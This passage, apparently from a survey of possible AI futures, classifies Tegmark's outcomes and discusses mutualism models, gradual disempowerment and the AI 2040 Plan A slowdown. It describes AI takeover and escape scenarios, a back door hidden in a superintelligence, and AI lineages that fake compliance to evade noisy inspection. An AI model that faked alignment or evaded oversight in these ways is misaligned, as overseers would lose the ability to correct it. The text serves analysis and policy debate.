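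| How many powers hold AI? | The World State and MAD World |

Whether people can correct an AI is easy to confuse with whether it still depends on them. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes a world called Singularia, in which AI no longer needs human data, hardware or energy to grow stronger. Until AI reaches that point, people with no technical means of correcting it might still be able to cut off its chips or electricity. In Singularia the AIs behave like benevolent gods and solve people's material problems, so people can live well after losing control, at least while the AIs remain benevolent.

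Stability also requires more than popular support. Bostrom asks what it would take for humanity to choose to stop at a plateau. Enough people would have to want it, no country or underground group could continue the research, and the policy would have to survive for tens of thousands of years. Enforcement also could not rely on methods that would themselves transform human life, as mind control might. These conditions are very demanding for a permanent limit, but much less so for one meant to last thirty years. Bostrom thinks a plateau could outlast a cycle of collapses, because a government with strong enough surveillance might be able to prevent further change.

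The number of groups that control a superintelligence also affects stability. If rival groups each confine one, Tegmark expects the side that thinks it is ahead to be tempted to strike first. The weaker side would then be tempted to neglect confinement to win. Having only one group in control avoids this race but raises the question of who can restrain that group.

### A procedure for the three families

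The following procedure sorts futures into containment, breakaway growth and symbiosis. It combines questions from these lists but does not appear in any of them. The reader chooses a date, answers the questions for the world on that date, and stops at the first yes.

1. Do people deliberately hold the capability, number or reach of AI well below what is technically possible, either themselves or through a machine they built to do it? If so, the future is **containment**.
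2. Has AI capability or AI-run production grown by feeding on itself, faster than people could correct or stop it? If so, it is **breakaway growth**.
3. Do people and highly capable AI both do better because of the other? If so, it is **symbiosis**.

If every answer is no, the future lies outside the three families. A limit counts as containment only if AI would become much stronger or spread much further without it. This excludes ordinary safety rules, such as a ban on chatbots that help to make weapons.

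The practical sign of breakaway growth is that it continues without human consent or labour, since people who still supply something essential can usually object. Stability and the number of powers distinguish variants within a family of outcomes, but they don't determine which family an outcome belongs to. An analyst can test stability by repeating the procedure for a later date and checking whether the answer changes.

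The order of the questions is a matter of judgement. Control comes before mutual gain because people cannot rely on a benefit that a far stronger party could withdraw at any time. The table shows the procedure applied to Tegmark's twelve outcomes.

| Outcome | What decides it | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | Free superintelligences respect property rights, but people don't control them | Breakaway growth |
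| Benevolent Dictator | AI runs society by strict rules that most people welcome | Breakaway growth |
| Egalitarian Utopia | People share everything that robots make, and superintelligence doesn't exist | Symbiosis if the robots gain too; otherwise outside |
| Gatekeeper | People build one superintelligence to prevent any other | Containment |
| Protector God | A hidden AI lets people feel that they are in charge | Breakaway growth |
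| Enslaved God | People confine a superintelligence and use what it invents | Containment |
| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of people | Breakaway growth |
| Descendants | AIs replace people, who regard them as worthy heirs | Breakaway growth |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some people, who lament their fate | Breakaway growth |
| 1984 | A surveillance state bans certain AI research | Containment |
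| Reversion | People return to life without modern technology | Containment |
| Self-destruction | People wipe themselves out before building superintelligence | Outside |

Six outcomes are breakaway growth, four are containment, and at most one is symbiosis. The list includes several pleasant worlds, but most of them depend on the goodwill of an AI that nobody can overrule, so they are not classed as symbiosis. If the criterion of mutual gain were applied before the criterion of control, the Libertarian Utopia, Benevolent Dictator and Protector God could all move to symbiosis, and the other nine outcomes would stay where they are.

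### Hard cases

The benevolent dictator is the hardest of these to place. People have food, safety and almost any experience they ask for, though many find life pleasant but meaningless. Some want more freedom but keep quiet because challenging the AI would be suicidal. The AI doesn't need people for labour or energy, but if its goal is human happiness, it arguably achieves that goal by serving them, and a reader who counts that as a gain could fairly call the arrangement symbiosis. The procedure rules this out only because its first criterion is control. The scenario isn't containment either, even though the dictator forbids scientists to build a rival superintelligence, because people didn't build the dictator to keep AI limited.

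People build the gatekeeper to limit AI, so it counts as containment even though it improves itself to superintelligence and nobody can ever switch it off. This classification is uncomfortable, but ordinary citizens in the 1984 outcome cannot lift the limit on AI either. Containment means that people chose the limit, though those who live under it later may have had no say.

In the enslaved god scenario, people benefit greatly from AI while limiting its reach, two aims that Tegmark says conflict. To be safe from a breakout, people can use only the inventions that they understand and can build themselves, so they get less technology than a free superintelligence could give them. They would also have to keep managing the AI well over the long term. Most organisations fall apart within decades, and Tegmark names the Catholic Church as the only one to have survived for two thousand years. If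 the AI escapes, the future becomes breakaway growth, and if its owners misuse its inventions, they may destroy themselves.

It is also unclear whether the AI gains anything from this outcome. If it has conscious experiences, Tegmark suggests, its confinement could amount to solitary imprisonment. In the zookeeper scenario, the AI presumably gets something from keeping people, but the people are miserable. Survival is therefore a poor test of symbiosis, because sorting futures only by whether humans and AI both exist would group these two scenarios with real partnerships.

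Mergers between humans and machines raise a different difficulty, because it is no longer clear what "both sides" means. Bostrom describes uploading, in which engineers scan a brain in detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and run the result on a computer. Copying an upload might take minutes or hours, so their population could grow explosively. To people who had stayed biological, this would look like breakaway growth, even though every upload had once been a person.

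It makes sense to answer for the people who have not merged. If none are left, the three families no longer apply. Partial mergers are easier to judge, because one can ask who controls the connection. The Egalitarian Utopia, which Tegmark takes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*, has a network of brain implants called Vertebrane. It gives people instant access to information, but its computers can also immobilize anyone who seems about to commit a crime. Whoever sets the rules for those computers has more power than the users.

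### Futures outside the three families

Collapse is the clearest case because a nuclear war or a pandemic could leave no AI to contain or live with. AI could also contribute to such a disaster without ever escaping control, as in Misuse Doom.

Stalled progress is harder to classify. Containment requires someone to hold AI back, so a stall for technical reasons doesn't count, even if the result looks the same from outside. Enduring Complementarity is fairly close to symbiosis, because AI still complements workers and most people do well. A stall at a much lower level of capability would fit none of the families, because people would have no highly capable AI to live with.

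In another group of outsiders, AI obeys someone, but not most people. In the Permanent Underclass, machines do almost all the work, and a person's prospects depend on the capital they owned when machines took over the work. In the World State, one operator commands a superintelligence that has taken over the world. A few people can still correct the AI in both cases, so neither is breakaway growth. Amadori and colleagues warn that even a democracy that won the race to superintelligence might fall to a sudden coup by whoever controlled the system, perhaps an engineer who had hidden a back door in it.

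These cases show a weakness in all three families, which treat people as a single party. A country could pass the test for symbiosis on average while half its population lost everything. For any future in which some people control AI, it therefore helps to also ask how many powers control it, and then who gains.

### What a good taxonomy needs

A taxonomy is exclusive if no future belongs to more than one class, and exhaustive if every future belongs to at least one. It is decidable if two informed people who read the same description of a future would put it in the same class. No list here clearly meets all three criteria.

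| List | Exclusive? | Exhaustive? | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dator | No, some pictures fit two types | Nearly, but it omits unchanging and unknowable futures | Partly, since it relies on the sorter's judgement |
| Bostrom | Mostly | Nearly, but a permanent collapse that people survive has no place | Mostly, thanks to numerical thresholds |
| Baum and colleagues | No, some scenarios fit several classes | Nearly, since other scenarios appear unlikely | No, the status quo has fuzzy borders |
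| Tegmark | No, some outcomes can be combined | No, stalled progress is missing | Mostly, for a reader who knows all the facts |
| Mundie | Partly, since symbiosis shades into merger | No, containment and collapse are missing | Partly |
| Borretti | Mostly, but no question governs the first fork | Nearly | Mostly, though alignment is hard to verify |
| Amadori and colleagues | No, many experts hold parts of several doctrines | No, a predicted halt to AI has no place | Partly |

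The outcomes in Tegmark's list overlap deliberately. For example, a gatekeeper could keep superintelligence from emerging in an egalitarian utopia, so both outcomes would hold at once. Baum and colleagues also acknowledge overlaps in their list, such as a technological breakthrough that leads to catastrophe or to expansion into space. Their status quo category has a more basic problem, because continuing an existing trend could end the status quo. Population growth and faster computers are both existing trends, but if the trend in computing continues for long enough, the result may be a radical transformation.

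Whether a scenario can be identified also depends on who is trying to identify it. Readers of *Life 3.0* can recognise the protector god scenario because the book explains it, but the people living in it can't, since the AI hides and disguises its help as luck. They might believe that they lived in an egalitarian utopia, and public opinion surveys would support that belief. A government using a taxonomy as a warning system would need criteria that it could check from inside the scenario, such as whether engineers can still shut down a data centre.

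Overlaps and gaps between classes matter more for some uses than for others. They make it as hard to assign probabilities to classes as to scenarios, but a workshop can manage with them. A list is also easy to make exhaustive, because a writer can always add a class called "other".

The procedure for the three families does that with its category for outsiders. Its categories are mutually exclusive only because the reader stops at the first yes. Its weakest point is decidability, since two readers who disagree about whether the robots in the Egalitarian Utopia have any interests will classify that future differently, however much they know about its economy.

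## What makes a future symbiotic

The word "symbiosis" entered computing largely through *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), an article by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food because its larva feeds inside the tree's ovary. Licklider hoped that people and computers would come to need each other in a similar way.

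Licklider based his proposed division of labour partly on a small experiment. In 1957 he recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. A computer could do that work, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with very unlikely situations.

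Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. In the first, the machine only extends a person's arm or eye. In the second, engineers have tried to automate everything and failed, and the remaining staff do whatever the machine can't, so they are there "more to help than to be helped". An office worker who spends the day correcting an AI system's mistakes is arguably in the second arrangement, even if the employer calls it a partnership.

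Licklider also expected symbiosis to end. He conceded that machines would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and guessed the partnership might last 15 years, though it could be "10 or 500". Later writers have mostly dropped the time limit. Mundie, for example, treats symbiosis as a possible end state. Designers now also use the word for existing products. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of research on complying with the European Union's AI Act, identifies trustworthiness, robustness and sustainability as the properties of a symbiotic relationship, though all three describe a good tool at least as well as a partner.

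### Mutualism, commensalism and parasitism

Biologists use "symbiosis" more broadly. The German mycologist Anton de Bary introduced the term in the nineteenth century for unrelated organisms that persistently live together, whether or not both benefit. *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* distinguishes the three usual types by how the association affects each partner's fitness, roughly its success in reproducing.

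| Type | Effect on the partners | A human–AI relation of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | Both gain | AI does useful work, and people respond by running more copies of it |
| Commensalism | One gains and the other is unaffected | AI agents multiply on spare computing power and have no effect on people |
| Parasitism | One gains at the other's expense | A chatbot's use spreads while its users lose the ability to work without it |

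Writers on AI therefore use "symbiosis" to mean mutualism, a relationship in which both sides gain. *Common themes in nutrient acquisition by plant symbiotic microbes* reports that one group of biologists strongly discourages treating the two words as synonyms, because a parasite is also a symbiont. The distinction matters for AI too, because close and lasting contact between people and machines does not show that both benefit.

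Measuring an AI's gain by its number of copies avoids the question of whether it has feelings, but the same measure works badly for people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes domestication as a mutualism in which one partner gains substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care. Chickens far outnumber people, so by fitness they have benefited enormously from farming. By the same measure, humans could count as better off under Tegmark's zookeeper if it kept enough of them. For humans, "doing better" therefore has to include how they live and how much say they have.

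A relationship can also change type. *Definitions of parasitism, considering its potentially opposing effects at different levels* describes a continuum from parasitism to mutualism, along which two species may shift over time. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) models such a shift for one person and one machine. With each prompt, the machine learns more about the user and the user's surroundings and adapts its answers. Eventually the user can no longer deal with those surroundings effectively alone, while the machine still gains information.

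According to *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, mutualisms are always at risk of breaking down because natural selection favors partners that invest as little as possible. Mutualisms are still common in nature, so something must often keep both partners investing. Two formal models from 2026 are attempts to find what might do this for people and AI.

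### Two growing populations

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat humans and AI as two populations that affect each other's growth. The AI population consists of lineages, such as the copies of one model family. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either provides a service to people, which uses a fraction c of the resources it could have used to multiply, or uses all of those resources to multiply. Lo and Zhao call a copy's behaviour aligned when it provides the service. This is narrower than the usual meaning of alignment because it covers an AI's behaviour but not its goals.

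Helping people can give a lineage an advantage after a disaster. With probability p in each cycle, a shared failure, such as a fault in the model's weights, hits every copy in a lineage at once. People then decide which copies to restore, and may favour those that helped them. Without disasters, helping gives no advantage, because lineages that contributed nothing also benefit when AI makes humanity richer and people then build more data centres.

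Suppose people restore only aligned copies and AI cannot restore itself. If f is the aligned share of a lineage, its growth is proportional to f in a disaster and to 1 − cf in a normal cycle. Growth compounds, so long-run success depends on the average logarithm:

p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − cf)

This is highest at f = p/c, or at f = 1 if p/c is greater than 1. A lineage that never helped would grow fastest until the first disaster and then vanish, so some alignment survives as insurance against disasters.

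Two things reduce that share. People sometimes restore the wrong copies, and AI may be able to restore itself. Let s be the probability that people restore an aligned copy and 1 − s the probability that they restore a self-directed one. Let h be the AI's own capacity for restoration divided by people's capacity. The share that grows fastest is then

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

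with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1.

The human population grows at the rate

γ + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

Here γ is the growth rate without AI, β₊ the benefit from aligned activity and β₋ the harm from self-directed activity. Λ, the exposure, measures how strongly AI affects people, and rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to them. If exposure can rise to a maximum of Λₘₐₓ, human growth stays positive only if the aligned share exceeds

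f_req = (β₋ − γ/Λₘₐₓ)/(β₊ + β₋)

The key inequality is therefore **f\* > f_req**, where f\* is the alignment that AI's own growth favours and f_req is the alignment that people need. This inequality is not guaranteed to hold. Lo and Zhao prove that if f\* is smaller than f_req, and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually declines towards zero.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose disasters hit one cycle in 20 (p = 0.05) and helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources (c = 0.10). Without AI, the human population would grow by about 10 per cent per generation (γ = 0.10). Benefit and harm are equally strong (both 0.20), and exposure can rise to 2. The required share is then (0.20 − 0.05)/0.40, or 37.5 per cent.

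| | Aligned share f* | Human growth while AI is scarce (Λ = 0.5) | Human growth when AI is abundant (Λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People restore fairly accurately (s = 0.95, h = 0.1) | 34% | +7% | −3% |
| People restore perfectly (s = 1, h = 0.1) | 40.5% | +8% | +2% |
| People restore perfectly, but AI is more self-reliant (s = 1, h = 0.2) | 31% | +6% | −5% |

The AI in the first row behaves the same way throughout, but there is more of it in the last column, so a mixture that people could outgrow at first becomes fatal. While AI is scarce, the three cases look almost alike, so decades of prosperity would be poor evidence about which one people were in.

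The insurance can also weaken. AI may get better at restoring itself, or become so numerous that human repairs are spread too thinly to matter. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. At the other extreme, Lo and Zhao show that in their model, AI that cannot restore itself at all cannot drive humanity to extinction, because a shrinking human population would repair less and the AI population would collapse first.

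Steady rewards work better than rescue after disasters. If people reward favoured copies in normal times with a fraction B of their usual yield, full alignment becomes the best strategy once (2s − 1)B is at least c. With the numbers in the first row, a reward of about 11 per cent is enough. Lo and Zhao also tested 400,000 random combinations of values, with AI unable to restore itself. The aligned share exceeded the required share in 2.4 per cent of them without rewards and in 36.4 per cent with a reward of 20 per cent. The ranges were illustrative, so neither figure is a probability of survival, but the difference suggests that effort put into steady rewards would be worthwhile.

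### Mutualism that depends on governance

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, makes governance part of the model. The goal is "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI develop together while institutions keep the benefits reciprocal and the arrangement reversible. The model scores each state of the world by

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

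where S is safety, U mutual usefulness, R reversibility, D the AI's freedom to develop and C conflict. The Greek letters are weights, unrelated to the symbols in the other model. In simulations of a simplified version, Chakraborty compared three levels of governance.

| | Coexistence index | AI domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
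| Excessive governance | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

In Chakraborty's model, the relationship between humans and AI is more stable when benefits are balanced, governance is moderate and AI does not start far ahead. Chakraborty ran the model from 1,225 starting points, varying the level of AI development and the strength of governance. About 52.5 per cent of runs ended in coexistence, 40.5 per cent in domination by AI and 7 per cent in a state where neither side gained much. The initial level of AI development mattered most. Increasing AI's gains from the relationship helped only up to a point, after which domination became more likely. Excessive governance prevented domination, but it also suppressed useful development and slowed the system's recovery when governance itself suffered a shock.

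These results are weaker evidence than their precision suggests. The equations are written so that governance reduces conflict, so the finding that governance stabilises the system is partly an assumption. Chakraborty also proves that the system always settles into one stable state if restraints such as governance are stronger than the mutual benefits that drive growth. But the simulations have three kinds of ending depending on the starting point, so they cannot meet that condition, and the proof does not apply to them.

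Neither model is fitted to data, and both leave out most of politics, including rival states and companies that own the AI and keep the profits. The AI systems don't plan ahead or deceive people strategically, although Lo and Zhao do include lineages that succeed by merely looking aligned. They also measure human success by population growth, which is an odd choice because birth rates have fallen in most rich countries as life there has improved. Their threshold is better read as a condition for survival than for a good life. The models do show that mutual benefit today doesn't guarantee mutual benefit later, even if neither side turns hostile.

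### What management adds

A managed symbiosis has institutions meant to keep the benefit mutual and the arrangement reversible. It doesn't have to limit what AI can do. In Lo and Zhao's terms, the institutions would check which systems help people, reward those systems, and make everyone share the cost of checking.

Punishment is harder to get right. Lo and Zhao give an example in which real compliance reduces an AI lineage's growth by 10 per cent, faking it reduces growth by 15 per cent, and inspectors misjudge one case in ten. Compliance is the best strategy only if the penalty for bad behaviour is between about 12 and 56 per cent of growth. A lower penalty isn't worth avoiding, while a higher one makes faking more attractive than complying, because honest systems are sometimes penalised by mistake and successful fakes never are.

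Management also has to continue. Suppose people stop favouring the systems that help them, and helping makes fully aligned lineages shrink by 5 per cent per cycle relative to self-directed ones. Over a human generation of 50 cycles, their relative size would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08).

Chakraborty's principle of reversibility is that AI should prefer actions that people can pause, undo or correct when much is uncertain. A hospital can redo a bad staff schedule the next morning, but replacing its schedulers after ten years without training any is harder. The arrangement as a whole stays reversible only if people keep the skills and equipment to manage without AI, and they have little reason to when AI is reliable. Lo and Zhao calculate that selection among humans favours a share of independence equal to the chance of a serious AI failure divided by the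 disadvantage of staying independent. If such a failure strikes one generation in 20 and the disadvantage is 30 per cent, the share is only about 17 per cent. Institutions that want more independence would have to pay for it, as governments pay for armies in peacetime.

### The objection from gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over society through a long series of useful steps, without any AI seizing power. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work and cooperation. AI that replaces people weakens both their ability to steer these systems and the systems' need for them.

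- **Economy:** Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and most consumers have money because they work. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose out to companies that don't. As wages shrink, so does the influence of ordinary buyers.
- **Culture:** Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas with each other could remove this limit.
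- **State:** Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits and polices its citizens with machines has less reason to listen. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue.

Using one system to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a government that no longer needs them.

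Disempowerment is a serious objection to symbiosis as a goal because its early stages would look like success. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, with less crime and better public services, while their share of influence falls towards zero. A survey of living standards would show mutual gain. Absolute disempowerment could follow, with AI-run businesses outbidding people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

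Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that the argument includes only feedback that makes things worse. Societies notice what is happening to them, disagree about it and organise, and people decide whether to use what technology makes possible. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause a social rupture before the technology arrives. This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which people gradually lose power without resisting. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider why people wouldn't stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Resistance is also most effective while strikes and votes still have influence, so Jedlička may be right about the earlier decades and Kulveit and colleagues about the later ones. Even if people do fight over AI, their society won't necessarily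 end up in symbiosis with it.

Another reply, from the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, is that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* cites this as the opposing view to its own conclusion, which rests on a model of peaceful bargaining between unequal parties. Barnett's point is a good answer to fears of a deliberate attack but a much weaker answer to fears of gradual disempowerment, because a company that bids up the price of electricity can hurt people without wanting to.

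Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their argument seems strongest on incentives and weakest on inevitability, since they don't estimate how fast the pressures would act or how much resistance would stop them.

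### Telling symbiosis from dependence

Kulveit and colleagues say it is an open research question how AI that strengthens people differs from AI that displaces their influence. They propose measuring, among other things, how much money AI spends without supervision, how many major company decisions it makes and how complex laws become. The signs below combine some of these proposals with points from the two models.

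| What to check | Sign of symbiosis | Sign of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Work without AI | People can still do essential tasks, if more slowly | Essential work stops when the system is off |
| Restarting after a failure | People choose which systems to restore and can leave one off | AI restores itself, or nobody can afford to leave it off |
| Training | Employers keep teaching beginners | Training ends in any field that AI might take over |
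| Oversight | People sometimes overrule AI, and the change lasts | Approval is automatic, or reviewers need another AI to understand the decision |
| Public revenue | The state still relies on people's work | The state relies mainly on AI profits |
| Law | Citizens can understand the rules that affect them | Citizens need AI to find out what the rules are |

Rising wages and quick recovery from a crisis can be falsely reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified projection in which wages rise during the early stages of automation but collapse before it is complete. Chakraborty's system without governance recovered quickly from shocks, but to a state with high conflict and little benefit for people.

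Averages can also hide exploitation. *Strategy Diversity Stabilizes Mutualism through Investment Cycles, Phase Polymorphism, and Spatial Bubbles*, a study of biological mutualism, shows that individual relationships can be parasitic even when both groups benefit on average. In a hospital, for example, AI might improve diagnosis overall because experienced doctors use it well, while trainees never learn to diagnose without it.

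The hospital could check for dependence by having its doctors assess some past cases without AI every year. A fall in their unaided results would be much stronger evidence of dependence than a growing gap between their results with and without AI, because the gap could also grow if the AI improved.

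## What makes a future one of containment

In a future of containment, people limit AI, either for a while or permanently, despite the risk of falling behind countries that don't. They might cap the computing power that anyone can use for training, forbid systems above a certain level of ability, require a person's approval before AI acts, or restrict who can use it.

| Form | The rule | When the rule ends |
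|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Nobody may build AI beyond a certain point | Never |
| Pause | Nobody may train stronger AI for now | On a set date, or when the world meets some condition |
| Capability ceiling | Developers may improve AI up to a set level | When governments raise or remove the ceiling |
| Restriction to narrow tools | AI may be very good at particular jobs but may not pursue goals on its own | Usually no date |

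If a pause has an end date, every company knows when the race will restart and can spend the interval preparing for it. A pause that lasts until AI is safe avoids this, but somebody has to decide what counts as safe. A ceiling that rises over time gives people a reason to support it, because they get better AI every year, but inspectors have to measure capability instead of only checking that machines are off. The restriction to tools is probably the hardest to define, because a program that books a flight and one that runs an airline differ mostly in degree.

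### Plan A

The most detailed containment scenario so far is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the group behind *AI 2027*. Its six authors recommend a course they call Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. The main events, as Hamamoto (2026) summarises them in *What Is AI 2040?*, are these:

- **2029:** The US proposes a deal and China accepts. Both countries declare their large stocks of AI chips and admit each other's inspectors. They stop all new training while engineers install monitoring equipment, but existing models keep serving customers.
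- **2030:** Research restarts under a shared ceiling, and most of the world has joined the deal.
- **2032:** The American economy grows by about 50 per cent in a year. Fees on computing power and robots pay for a "citizen's dividend" of $45,000 per person.
- **2035:** AI matches the top human experts in every field, and the countries stop there to work on alignment.
- **2040:** Regulators loosen the rules and developers move carefully towards superintelligence. People hand over so many institutions to AI that they could no longer shut it down.

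In this scenario, companies must publish nearly all their AI research from 2030, including how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. This should let outsiders spot dangerous experiments and hidden loyalties in a model. Companies would also have less reason to race for a better algorithm if their rivals could copy it at once. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so no single company or president controls all the expert-level AI systems.

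The deal lets countries build far more computing power, which would make a renewed race much faster if the deal collapsed. Each side can therefore destroy the computing power that the other has added since the agreement. New chips keep working only if the rival country regularly supplies a code. The US also builds its new data centres in Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada, within easy reach of the rival's army. If troops came to seize the data centres, the owners would wreck the chips first. Both countries would lose a lot of money but few lives, and would return to roughly the balance they had before the deal.

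Plan A recommends a course that its authors don't expect governments to take, and predicts what would follow if governments took it. Readers have found the recommendation and the prediction hard to separate. For example, the dividend averages only $1,200 for people outside the US in 2032, which the authors consider unfair but politically realistic. Daniel Kokotajlo concedes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the team could have made the difference clearer.

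### How the authors rate the alternatives

The authors compare Plan A with other ways the US could respond. The table gives Eli Lifland's median estimates, as Hamamoto reproduces them, for plans attempted from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five of the authors.

| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
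|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's programme and spends the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

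All five authors think Plan D is the most likely. Plan A has a lower risk of takeover than Plan D. Of the futures that avoid takeover, about 58 per cent are also great under Plan A (42/72), compared with 40 per cent under Plan D (10/25), presumably because power is less concentrated under Plan A.

The five authors agree more on the order of the plans than on the size of the differences between them. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range only from 70 to 81 per cent under Plan A, but from 10 per cent (Kokotajlo) to 55 per cent (Ryan Greenblatt) under Plan D. Moving from Plan D to Plan A therefore adds at least 60 percentage points by Kokotajlo's estimates and at most 26 by Greenblatt's. In an earlier set of plans, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at 7 per cent under a version of Plan A with a ten-year international slowdown. None of the five now puts the risk under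 Plan A below 19 per cent, although the two versions of the plan are not identical.

A co-author gives much higher figures in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*: a 95 per cent chance of a great future for a well-executed Plan A, 50 per cent for a crude ten-year cap on computing power and 20 per cent for Plan D. Much of the gap between 95 and 42 per cent probably arises because the higher figure assumes good execution, while Lifland's estimate covers good and bad attempts. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers. The estimates are also the opinions of people rating their own proposal, and a team that had spent a year on Plan B might have viewed that plan more favourably.

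The team gives no such figures for Plan S, an indefinite shutdown of frontier development. They think it might be better than Plan A if it lasted, but they expect even a well-run shutdown to collapse within a decade or so.

### Criticisms and replies

Some critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he struggles to know where to start. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a sympathetic survey of responses, accepts that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose the plan. This concession is fair because Plan A has major drawbacks and its main benefit is protection from superintelligence.

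Other critics think neither government would agree. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation, followed by an offer to China. He argues that Chinese companies copy so much from American ones that slowing the US would slow China too. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal might take over the AI companies, which the scenario doesn't explore. The policy commentator Séb Krier worries about expanding state power in the name of transparency. The authors reply that governments already have strong powers over AI companies, and that Plan A leaves each country to regulate its own industry instead of creating a global regulator.

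James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic economy could grow by 50 per cent in a year. The plan could survive slower growth, but growth also funds the dividend that gives voters a reason to keep the deal.

Publishing research helps secret projects, and nobody can reverse that. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that about 38 per cent of all progress would leak to secret projects under full transparency, compared with 7 per cent under strict secrecy. In return, the outside world would see about 90 per cent of the information that matters for safety decisions instead of none. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's page for *AI 2040* objects that, under uncertainty, people should prefer plans they can amend later. The objection is awkward for *AI 2040*, which includes reversibility among its own principles.

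The most detailed criticism comes from Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By one estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks (5² = 25 times as fast). In 2040 it could take less than a day (5⁴ = 625). Davidson would rather stop building chips and let software improve slowly, partly because governments could switch to building chips later, but nobody would want to destroy valuable data centres.

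Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra computing power also lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods. The choice depends on whether governments would destroy the data centres in a crisis, which Davidson doubts.

Supporters of Plan S, by contrast, find Plan A too permissive. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to reach wrong answers and press on regardless. He still sees some value in attempting Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down. Kokotajlo replies that a world that halted AI development would eventually fall behind any secret project, while Plan A lets legitimate projects move just fast enough to stay ahead. Plan S as written also allows chip factories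 to keep expanding, so it has a version of the problem Davidson raised.

### Other ways to hold AI back

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two of Soares's colleagues, compares four geopolitical paths. In the first, countries build an "off switch" (the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development) and eventually use it. In the second, the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In the third, governments continue today's light regulation. In the fourth, countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage.

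| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the judgement of two people who already favour a halt. Their argument for the off switch is stronger than the table, because it doesn't require agreement that AI is about to become dangerous. A government that expects to need a halt only in an emergency still has to install the equipment beforehand. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades. The Diplomacy scenario from the Centre for Future Generations closely resembles this path.

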